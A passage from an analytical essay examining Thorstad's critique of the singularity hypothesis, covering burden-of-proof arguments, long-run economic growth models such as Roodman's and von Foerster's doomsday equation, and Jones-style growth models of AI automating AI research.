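Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance, his term for a system's resistance to improvement, is much more detailed. Thorstad argues that in each part of it, Bostrom reads too much into a plausible scenario, restates the hope behind the singularity hypothesis, or misreads history.

Three scenarios are over-interpreted. In one, researchers create the first human-level AI by copying a human brain in software. This is hard, but improvements may then come quickly, because researchers can simplify the simulated neurons so that the copy runs faster, or copy the brains of people with other talents. Thorstad agrees that a new technology often improves quickly at first. But nothing in the scenario shows that the improvements would go on for long, and Bostrom concedes that they may soon meet diminishing returns. The other two scenarios, feeding an AI system far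 more information and running it on more or better hardware, also describe a likely gain without showing that improvement would continue.

Bostrom's remaining two reasons restate the hope. A single clever software insight might produce superintelligence in one leap, or an AI system's general reasoning might become good enough to take over the work of improving itself. Both are possible, but a sceptic who doubts that self-improvement will lead to superintelligence learns little from hearing that it might do so suddenly. The published paper treats emergent abilities, skills that appear abruptly as AI models get larger, similarly. Thorstad accepts that they are real, but wants a further argument before giving a leap to superintelligence more than a trivial probability.

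Bostrom cites Moore's law as evidence of falling recalcitrance. Thorstad thinks Bostrom misreads this history, and that it counts against an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad's sorting counts less against a claim of a smaller rise, because faster emulations, more data and more hardware could together produce several doublings before those gains ran out.

### Lowering the burden and shifting it

A reply lowers the burden of proof if it raises the prior probability, so that weaker evidence is enough. It shifts the burden if critics then have to produce their own evidence. Holden Karnofsky's replies mostly lower the burden. In an email that Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he described some of his estimates as attempts to rebut the idea of a "giant burden of proof".

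One of these estimates is based almost entirely on how long people have worked on AI, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. It gives an 8% chance of human-level general AI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Karnofsky's own estimate for AI that could automate scientific progress by 2100 was about two thirds. If one treats the two targets as roughly equivalent, moving from 20% to two thirds requires evidence that is only eight times as likely if such AI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't.

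However, this lowers the burden only for human-level AI, which Thorstad grants, and what happens next needs its own prior. The same reasoning partly extends to that later stage. AI systems have done a substantial share of AI research only very recently, so the absence of an explosion so far is weak evidence against a later one. Coefficient Giving similarly argues from ignorance that 120 years of steady economic growth is not enough to rule out another increase in the growth rate. These arguments keep the prior for an explosion from being tiny, but they don't make it high.

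Another reply is that many routes could lead to the same outcome. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier work that applies this idea to catastrophic risk by separating the possible paths to a catastrophe instead of treating the argument as one long chain. If five independent routes to an intelligence explosion each had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be almost 10%.

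But the routes are probably not independent. Brain emulation, more data and better software are different ways of reaching or slightly exceeding the human level, but going far beyond it by any of them requires improvements to keep coming. If there is only a 3% chance that they will continue for long enough, five routes that all depend on this cannot have a combined chance above 3%. The reply that there are many routes therefore lowers the burden of proof more for passing the human level than for going far beyond it.

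Defenders can make a stronger case by naming a mechanism. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, the growth that the hypothesis predicts no longer belongs with growth processes in general. Suppose there is an even chance that such a feedback loop will form, and a 1 in 10 chance that it would then produce a thousandfold rise. The overall probability of such a rise is at least 1 in 20, regardless of how bacteria grow. Both figures need support, and growth with a feedback loop can still slow down, as human population growth did even though people produce more people.

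Defenders of the hypothesis shift the burden of proof only when they state the conditions under which a mechanism would produce accelerating growth and give evidence that those conditions hold. A critic then has to say which condition fails or which measurement is wrong, because calling the conclusion extraordinary is no longer enough. Thorstad acknowledged in the interview that people have built opposing models of this kind, though he said he more often received other responses.

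Thorstad wanted to answer work at the standard of good peer-reviewed journals, not forum posts, and when he began planning a response around 2021, he thought Chalmers and Bostrom had given the singularity hypothesis enough weight to deserve one. That is a reasonable way to choose opponents, but it cannot show that nobody has a better argument. The lack of a convincing argument in 2010 or 2014 is also weak evidence against the hypothesis, because AI systems were then doing very little AI research for anyone to measure. This does not lower the burden of proof, but newer arguments need answers of their own.

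Critics also have a burden of proof. When Kirk-Giannini introduced *Rebooting the Singularity* online, he remarked that an academic paper could not rely on made-up priors without published evidence. By the same standard, anyone who uses a prior as low as 1 in 1,000 to dismiss the hypothesis must justify the comparison class behind it. Some defenders also argue that growth at a constant rate would be just as extraordinary. If economic history supports that claim, much more of the burden would shift to critics.

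## Long-run economic growth and what can continue

Steady growth of a few percent a year looks normal because nobody alive remembers anything else. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), argues that today's rate is very high by historical standards and can't last. If so, critics of the singularity hypothesis can't treat steady growth as a neutral default.

### Six world economies per atom

Suppose the world economy grows by 2% a year, roughly the recent pace in the richest countries. It then doubles every 35 years, which makes about 234 doublings in 8,200 years:

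$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}$$

Karnofsky compares this with the number of atoms in the galaxy. He takes a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass and treats all of it as hydrogen, which gives about $5.4 \times 10^{69}$ atoms. Hydrogen is the lightest atom, so this count is, if anything, too high. He assumes nobody can get beyond the galaxy in that time, because that would require travelling faster than light. Each atom would then have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy.

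One objection is that economic value isn't made of atoms, so people might keep creating better things without using more material. Karnofsky accepts that this is imaginable but thinks it would take a radical transformation of human life. He wrote a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, to answer the objection. Slower growth only postpones the problem, since at 1% a year the economy reaches the same size after about 16,300 years.

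A faster-growing economy reaches the limit sooner. By Karnofsky's figures, an economy that doubled every year could continue to do so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most 20 years. An explosion therefore can't continue indefinitely either, but the economy would need only ten doublings to grow a thousandfold.

### Slowing down is not extraordinary

Karnofsky's three possible futures are stagnation, in which growth slows or ends; explosion; and collapse, in which a catastrophe wrecks the economy. The arithmetic rules out endless growth at 2%, but it gives no reason to expect one of the three over the others.

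A slowdown could be gradual. If growth became linear, with the economy adding 2% of its present size every year, the percentage growth rate would fall to 1% after 50 years. After 8,200 years the economy would be 165 times its present size, which is plausible.

The arithmetic also doesn't show that growth must change soon. Another century at 2% would make the economy about seven times larger, which is still far below the limit. Steady growth is therefore a reasonable forecast for 2100, even if it is an absurd one for the year 10,000. If the change were equally likely to come in any of the next 82 centuries, there would be about a 1.2% chance of it coming in this one, and it could be a slowdown.

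Ruling out endless steady growth does make an explosion at some point more probable. Suppose someone looking 8,200 years ahead gives steady growth 80%, a slowdown 15% and an explosion 5%. If they rule out steady growth and keep the other two in proportion, a slowdown rises to 75% and an explosion to 25%. An explosion is now five times as likely as before, but a slowdown is still three times as likely as an explosion. Thorstad can accept this, because low confidence in an explosion doesn't commit him to endless steady growth.

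Another reason Karnofsky expects an explosion rather than a slowdown is that growth has accelerated over the long run, so an explosion would arguably be "right on trend". This argument depends on whether the historical record shows that acceleration.

### Fitting accelerating growth to history

The economist Michael Kremer tested the idea in 1993 with population estimates going back a million years. His model assumes that a larger population produces more new ideas, which everyone can use, so technology improves faster. It also assumes that better technology feeds more people, so the population grows until it reaches the new limit. Together these assumptions imply that the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth. Kremer found that this held for most of history.

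He also compared societies that had no contact with one another, such as those separated by rising seas at the end of the last ice age. Those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is valuable because it doesn't depend on fitting one curve to the history of the whole world.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar model to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. His main series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Without its random terms and a term for depreciation, the model is

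$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}$$

where $y$ is GWP, $s$ is a constant and $B$ measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. A positive $B$ means hyperbolic growth. Roodman's estimate was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes about 3.5 times larger.

Roodman added random shocks so that a plague or an early invention could shift the whole path. He hoped this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, output in the fitted model reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in $10^{69}$. That chance is calculated as if the equation were correct. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a less technical account from the same year, Roodman notes that his simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. He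 doesn't expect infinite output, and reads the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse.

He also argues that accelerating growth is easier to explain than steady growth. In his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Investment doubles all four over a generation. Output quadruples, because the economy has twice the inputs and gets twice as much from each. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it triples each factor, and output rises ninefold, to 36. This doesn't happen in standard growth models, because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of investment.

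### How far the record supports the curve

The early data are poor. Roodman's GWP figure for 10,000 BCE multiplies an estimated 4 million people by $400 each, a conventional figure for bare subsistence. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates many researchers use, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so early GWP figures are mainly population figures multiplied by a roughly constant income. Kremer's and Roodman's results are therefore not independent.

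Bad data can't easily explain the acceleration. Growth from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion is about 15.5 doublings in 12,000 years, or one every 780 years on average, while the latest doubling took only 19. If the first figure were ten times too high or too low, the average would still be between 640 and 990 years. But the data can't establish how growth got from the slow rate to the fast one.

Growth may have sped up in a few jumps. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that world output is a sum of several exponential processes, each faster than the one before, which correspond to the toolmaking, agricultural and industrial revolutions. Roodman's own test gives this view some support. He fitted his model only to data from before each date and then predicted the next value. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, and he concluded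 that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* finds a different mixture, in which population grew exponentially at first and hyperbolically only from about 1700.

Whether past growth followed a smooth curve or a series of jumps affects the forecast. On a smooth hyperbola, growth speeds up simply because the economy gets bigger. If growth came in jumps, another acceleration needs a new cause, and there are only two clear examples in 100 centuries, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. That is a base rate of about 2% per century. Though rare, such a jump could be very large. According to Roodman, Hanson expected the economy to double in a matter of days after the next one.

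Recent growth fits the smooth curve badly. Roodman found that the four values since 1990 were all lower than his model predicted. One can see how much this matters from the equation above. If $g$ is the current growth rate, then ignoring random shocks

$$\text{time until infinity} = \frac{1}{B\,g}$$

A date of 2047 implies that the economy was already growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. But it had doubled since 2000, a rate of about 3.7% a year. Putting that rate into the formula moves the date to about 2070, and using the 2% typical of the richest countries moves it to about 2110.

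Some fits avoid the problem because they leave out recent decades. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) found that world output grew even faster than a simple hyperbola, but its data end in 1973, just before most of the slowdown.

### The end of the world on 13 November 2026

One hyperbolic forecast has already reached its date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three researchers, from the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, suggested that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population might grow faster. Their best fit was

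$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $N$ is the population and $t$ is the year. The typical error was only 7%. At $t = 2026.87$, in the middle of November 2026, the formula goes to infinity.

Von Foerster's predicted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was never meant seriously. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster chose his own birthday as a joke. The day passed with a little over 8 billion people alive.

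The formula did well for longer than one might expect:

| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Growth rate the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.8% |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion | 16% |

As late as 1987, Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and was falling, while the hyperbolic formula required more than 2.1% every year from about 1980. Population stayed close to the formula's curve into the 1990s only because it had earlier been above it. Anyone checking a hyperbolic forecast should therefore watch the growth rate, which can start falling many years before the total drops noticeably below the curve.

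The forecast had also seemed to be getting more precise. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and thought they could do so to within about ten. The improvement is less impressive when the error is measured as a share of the time remaining, roughly 25% for the first two and 15% for the others. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove something similar in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* for a random model of AI improving AI. In their model, even when an explosion is coming, uncertainty about the date does not shrink relative to the time left.

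Von Foerster didn't expect the curve to continue. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes the forecast in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past data can't predict a system that regulates itself. The 1960 paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to just above two children. Families have since become much smaller in most of the world, largely by choice.

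This forecast failed for a particular reason, so its failure doesn't show that every hyperbolic curve will fail. Coefficient Giving argues that the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries develop, broke the loop in which more output led to more people and more people led to more ideas. That would explain why world growth accelerated over 10,000 years and why output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150 years.

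AI could restore the loop, because an economy can spend its output on computers that run more AI workers, and falling birth rates wouldn't limit their number. Other things, such as a chip shortage or government limits on AI, could still break it. The long record therefore supports the conditional claim that growth tends to accelerate when output feeds back into the number of minds producing ideas. It doesn't show whether or when AI will restore that loop.

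### Economic and technological singularities

Several readers raised growth economics in an online discussion of Thorstad's paper. One cited a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu on whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold. The reader took it to show that hyperbolic growth is possible even if research has strongly diminishing returns, and added that standard growth models predict such growth if AI can do most useful work and people can turn output into more AI workers. Another reader cited Roodman and said that the continuation of a long historical pattern is hardly extraordinary.

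Thorstad replied that his paper is about a technological singularity, not an economic one. He also accused his critics of confusing accelerated growth (a higher rate) with accelerating growth (a rising rate). China's growth of 10% a year was fast, but it was exponential, which means the rate was constant.

Growth can be very fast without accelerating. One participant proposed to define the singularity as a tenfold rise in the size of the economy within a decade, which constant growth of 26% a year would achieve. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025), a review of the economics, gives a better-grounded example. In its model, machines replace human labour in production, but land stays fixed and earns 5% of income. If technology improves by 1% a year, automation raises steady growth from about 1.5% to 20% a year. Life would change very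 quickly, but the growth rate would rise once and then stay constant. In a version without the land constraint, growth keeps accelerating as the machines improve.

Thorstad is less convincing about the past. He called it "deeply misleading" to say that economic growth has accelerated for most of history, because the fastest sustained growth has been exponential, and the world merely moved from slower modes to faster ones. But a series of such moves still raises the growth rate over time, even if the rate is constant between them. Trammell and Korinek describe constant exponential growth as a "recent historical anomaly" and see no reason to insist that growth can't accelerate again. Thorstad's account does count against extending a smooth hyperbola, since it requires a new cause for each jump.

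It is harder to say whether the economic and technological theses are separate. Critics pointed out that the economist William Nordhaus had used "economic singularity" for much the same idea. In a 2021 paper, Nordhaus asked whether rapid progress in computing and AI would make economic growth accelerate sharply, and devised tests for signs of it. The tests suggested that such a singularity was not near, which supports Thorstad, though they used data from before AI systems could do much research. But the mechanism Nordhaus tested starts with technology, which supports Thorstad's critics.

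The two theses still concern different quantities, economic output and intelligence. World output rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019 without anything like a matching rise in the intelligence of individual people. An economy can evidently grow explosively, by historical standards, because there are more minds with better tools and more knowledge. AI systems could also become far more intelligent while factories, construction and regulation hold output back. A forecast of 30% economic growth therefore doesn't imply that machines will surpass us in intelligence as far as we surpass mice.

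One of Thorstad's critics conceded this but thought it mattered less than Thorstad supposed. If AI makes research labour cheaper quickly enough, machines could do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people, even if no single machine is orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. The extra work would set off rapid progress in AI if it outpaced the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

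## Growth models of AI that does AI research

Whether research by AI can outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas depends mainly on two exponents in an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones used it to explain how technology improves when people do the research. Several recent models of an intelligence explosion use the same equation but replace the people with AI systems.

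### Jones's equation

The equation gives the speed at which technology improves:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

In the AI version, $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing power, $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the overall pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures $A$ by the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700.

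The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated effort, since two teams working at the same time may try the same idea, and for the time large groups spend on coordination. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if $\lambda = 1$, but raises it by only 41% if $\lambda = 0.5$.

The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which turns the speed of progress into a relative growth rate, $g$:

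$$g = \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{\delta L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If research labour stays constant, each doubling of $A$ divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

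With a fixed research staff, any $\beta$ above 0 makes growth slow down. When $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.7$, each doubling of $A$ takes 1.62 times as long as the one before, and ten doublings take about 200 times as long as the first. If the first took six months, all ten would take about a century.

In Jones's account, technology in the human economy kept growing exponentially because exponential population growth supplied more researchers. If the research workforce $L$ grows at a steady rate $n$, technology $A$ eventually grows at the steady rate $(\lambda/\beta)n$. With the same two exponents, a research workforce growing by 7% a year would keep technology growing by 10% a year.

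### Replacing people with AI systems

AI systems can increase the supply of researchers much faster than population growth can. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With a fixed amount of computing power $C$, and AI systems doing all the research, the amount of research labour is

$$L = CA$$

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

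and the percentage growth rate is now proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Better software adds researchers, which raises the growth rate through $\lambda$, but it also leaves harder problems, which lowers the growth rate through $\beta$. Growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which is the same as

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

Ord uses $r$ for the whole exponent on $A$, as in the equation for the types of growth near the beginning. From here on, $r$ means only $\lambda/\beta$, the returns to research.

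*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, asks whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips held constant, would at least double the algorithms' quality. If so, each doubling of the AI workforce would improve the algorithms enough to double the workforce again.

When $r$ is above 1, the formula also gives a date for infinity. Starting from $A = 1$ and a growth rate of $g_0$, the solution is

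$$A(t) = \left[1 - (\lambda-\beta)\,g_0 t\right]^{-1/(\lambda-\beta)}$$

The bracket shrinks to zero, and $A$ therefore goes to infinity, at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(\lambda-\beta)\,g_0}$$

This formula has the same form as the one for the date in Roodman's model of the world economy, with $\lambda - \beta$ in place of $B$. The date comes sooner if growth is already fast, or if the effect of adding researchers is much stronger than the effect of ideas becoming harder to find.

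The idea predates its use with Jones's equation. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the work behind Moore's law. By Ord's account, if the first doubling of computing speed took two years, researchers running at twice the speed would need one year for the next, then six months, and so on, so computing speed would become infinite after four years. In Jones's notation this is $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so the example leaves out any increase in the difficulty of research.

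### When falling productivity stops acceleration

Two cases with $\lambda = 1$ show what happens when ideas do get harder to find.

| | $\beta = 0.7$ | $\beta = 1.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, $r$ | 1.43 | 0.77 |
| Effort each doubling needs, compared with the last | 1.62 times | 2.46 times |
| AI research labour after each doubling, compared with before | 2 times | 2 times |
| Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | 0.81 times | 1.23 times |
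| Time for ten doublings, compared with the first | 4.7 times | 30 times |
| Research productivity after ten doublings | 1/128 of the starting level | 1/8,192 of the starting level |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | 8 times the starting rate | 1/8 of the starting rate |

Research productivity falls in both cases, so each doubling takes more research labour than the last. With $\beta = 0.7$, however, the supply of research labour grows faster than the amount needed. After ten doublings, a given amount of research produces only 1/128 of the percentage gain it produced at the start, but there is 1,024 times as much research labour, so the growth rate is eight times higher.

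Duplicated effort can change this result. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is still 0.7, doubling the AI workforce speeds up research by only 41%, but the next doubling of efficiency needs 62% more research. Each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on $\lambda$ as well as $\beta$.

These cases bear directly on a claim Thorstad made in a series of posts about the paper on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*. He argued that if each doubling of intelligence is harder to bring about than the last, "the pace of doubling will steadily slow", even if AI systems eventually do all the AI research. A reader in the online discussion of the paper called this wrong and noted that the mistake does not appear in the paper.

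The reader is right. If "harder" means that a doubling needs more research effort, the case with $\beta = 0.7$ is a counterexample. If it means that a doubling takes more time, the sentence is true only because it assumes the slowdown it is supposed to establish. The inference works for a fixed research staff but fails when the staff grows with the technology, as it does in the singularity hypothesis.

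The calculation also makes part of the disagreement between Thorstad and Bostrom look smaller, because ideas can get harder to find in Thorstad's sense while recalcitrance falls in Bostrom's. Bostrom's recalcitrance concerns absolute gains, while research productivity concerns percentage gains. With $\beta = 0.7$, after ten doublings of $A$, a unit of effort adds eight times as much to $A$ as it did at the start, so recalcitrance has fallen. But $A$ is now 1,024 times larger, so the percentage gain is 128 times smaller.

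Much of Thorstad's objection still holds. The equation doesn't guarantee that $r$ is larger than 1, and with $\beta = 1.3$ growth slows down even though AI does all the research. A defender still has to show that $r$ is large enough and stays large enough for many doublings. Estimates from records of past software research allow values on both sides of 1. But the fact that ideas get harder to find does not by itself show that growth will slow. A critic has to show how fast they get harder compared with how fast AI research labour grows.

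### Close to the threshold

The threshold $r = 1$ separates accelerating growth from slowing growth, but it is less sharp over the range that matters to most people. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

| $\beta$ | $r$ | Thousandfold rise | Millionfold rise | Formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 2.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.7 years |
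| 0.95 | 1.05 | 4.3 years | 7.3 years | 14.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years | never |
| 1.05 | 0.95 | 5.9 years | 14 years | never |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 15 years | 136 years | never |

The three middle rows show accelerating, steady and slowing growth. In all three, efficiency takes between four and six years to rise a thousandfold. Someone watching the first few doublings would have trouble telling them apart.

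If $r$ is barely above 1, growth can also accelerate slowly. With $\beta = 0.99$, the formula takes 72 years to reach infinity. A defender who showed only that $r$ was greater than 1 would have established acceleration, but not an explosion on any timescale that Bostrom had in mind.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows the opposite combination, in which growth is fast but its rate doesn't rise. METR evaluates the abilities of AI systems. In the model's sample runs, automation raises research output by orders of magnitude, and software improves very fast but more slowly than exponentially. This would be enough for many of the narrower claims about an intelligence explosion, but not for a definition that requires a rising growth rate.

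### Research fields that help one another

The discussion so far has assumed that computing power is fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) lets computing power and other inputs improve as well. It models an innovation network, a set of research sectors in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers, which then improve the software.

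The network contains two kinds of feedback: a technological loop, in which advances in one research sector help research in others, and an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

A stripped-down version with two sectors shows why the combination matters. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on both software and chips, and that their research labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. When that labour doubles, software gains $r_{\text{software}}$ doublings and chips gain $r_{\text{chips}}$ doublings. Because the two multiply, the supply of labour gains the sum of these. Growth accelerates if

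$$r_{\text{software}} + r_{\text{chips}} > 1$$

The software case above, with a return of 0.77, slowed down. Chip research with a return of 0.4 would also slow down on its own. Together they have a return of 1.17, and growth accelerates. Overall growth can therefore accelerate while productivity falls in every sector, even if no sector could sustain the acceleration alone.

The share of research that AI does also matters. If AI does so little chip research that doubling AI labour adds only 5% of a doubling to the research effort on chips, only 5% of $r_{\text{chips}}$ counts towards the sum. That small contribution can still bring the sum to the threshold if software is already close to it. Software with a return of 0.95 would need a chip return of about 1 to cross the threshold, but software with a return of 0.77 would need one above 4.6.

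Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. In this simulation, a singularity did not require robots in every laboratory and factory.

The six-year figure is conditional on AI taking over all software research, and the simulation doesn't show when or whether that will happen. The result is best taken as evidence that very rapid growth could follow full automation within a few years, if the trends used to calibrate the model continue. Davidson and colleagues add that their conclusion holds even if some tasks resist automation, provided that automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

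Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of such loops from the elasticity of each link, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of its links' elasticities, and the total is the sum of the loops' strengths. In the software-only model, efficiency affects further progress directly, with strength $1-\beta$, and through the supply of AI researchers, with strength $\lambda$. The total exceeds 1 when $\lambda > \beta$, as before.

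The strengths of the links multiply, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. In the software-only model, the link from better software to more research labour is an obvious one to question.

### Copies of one researcher

The equation $L = CA$ makes AI research labour proportional to effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson adopt this as their default assumption in *Rebooting the Singularity*, where they write it as $\gamma = 1$. For other values of $\gamma$, the relation would be

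$$L = (CA)^{\gamma}$$

and growth would accelerate only if $\gamma\lambda > \beta$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.7$, growth accelerates when $\gamma = 1$, is exactly exponential when $\gamma = 0.7$, and slows down below that. A moderate error in the assumption could reverse the conclusion.

When Kirk-Giannini introduced the paper online, a reader objected to the assumption and to giving AI researchers the same $\beta$ as human ones. The reader argued that doubling the time ChatGPT spends thinking, or the time its developers spend training it, does not make its results twice as good, and cited OpenAI's figures, in which steady gains in accuracy require exponential increases in computing power. The reader also argued that two AI systems running in parallel are not like two newly hired researchers, because the AI systems are identical, while people bring different ideas, training and backgrounds.

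Kirk-Giannini answered that accuracy on one task is the wrong comparison, since additional AI researchers would work on additional tasks. He imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones, as engineers already do. A laboratory that hired people instead would draw from a limited pool of talent, so later recruits would on average fall further and further below Ava's standard. He conceded that $\gamma = 1$ is not a conceptual truth, but was confident that it is approximately right for a human-level digital researcher.

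The reader accepted that a couple of extra Avas would add output roughly in proportion, but thought this would not hold for a large company staffed only by Avas, because it would have all of her blind spots and nobody to challenge them. Science usually advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement. Five copies of ChatGPT working on a project would probably not come up with ideas five times as good.

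Much of this disagreement is about $\lambda$. Even if effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers as Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume, the new ones could mostly repeat the work of the old. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.7$, acceleration requires each doubling of the workforce to speed up progress by more than 62%. The critic therefore only has to show that extra copies add less than this, not that they are useless, and Kirk-Giannini can defend acceleration without showing that a thousand Avas would do a thousand times the work of one.

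The value of $\lambda$ for copies cannot be determined from records of human research. An estimate from those records would be too low for copies of Ava, who are all equally able, if laboratories hired less able people as they grew, and too high if human teams benefited from their members' differences. A laboratory might also run several different models, or train copies in different specialities, which would weaken the groupthink objection. It would be useful to measure how research output rises as the number of AI researchers goes from ten to a hundred and then a thousand, but neither participant offered such a measurement.

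The critic's concession also allows for a middle position, in which acceleration begins and later stops. If additional copies remain useful enough to sustain acceleration through five doublings of software efficiency, and then mostly duplicate one another's work, efficiency would rise 32-fold before growth began to slow. That might be enough for a weak version of the singularity hypothesis, but it is far less than the thousandfold rise in Bostrom's example.

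A software improvement that halves the computing power needed to train a model doesn't necessarily halve the computing power needed to run it, and the same chips can support more AI researchers only if running each one takes less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore counts only the computing power that runs trained models. Treating the 700-fold fall in the computing power needed for training as a 700-fold rise in the number of possible AI researchers would need a separate argument.

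The same paper objects to measuring research labour as a single quantity. Under Jones's equation, a large enough number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is implausible, and so is the assumption that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models an explosion as requiring both efficiency and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) to rise fast enough. Very fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. This makes an explosion harder to get, but with estimates of both from recent AI progress, one still occurred in 49% of the paper's simulation runs.

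### What a model can establish

A growth model can show that an inference is invalid. Jones's equation does this for both Thorstad's sentence about the pace of doubling and Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues make the point about Good explicitly, noting that full automation of AI research may not lead to an explosion if returns diminish quickly enough or part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

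Growth models are also useful for deciding what to measure. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires each one-point rise to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, is about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. On that estimate, the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. They describe the uncertainty in both the data and the model as vast, so the gap between 9% and 15% doesn't justify much confidence either way.

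Jones's equation assumes that the exponents stay constant, but whether they do is an empirical question. The equation also has no ceiling, so diminishing returns can slow growth but never stop it. Even with $\beta = 1.3$, software efficiency eventually exceeds any given level. Ord regards this as a by-product of the simple mathematical form, because slightly more flexible equations easily produce a plateau. Changes in the exponents could also end an acceleration. For example, $r$ could fall from 1.43 during the first few doublings to 0.77 later if the remaining improvements are much harder to find.

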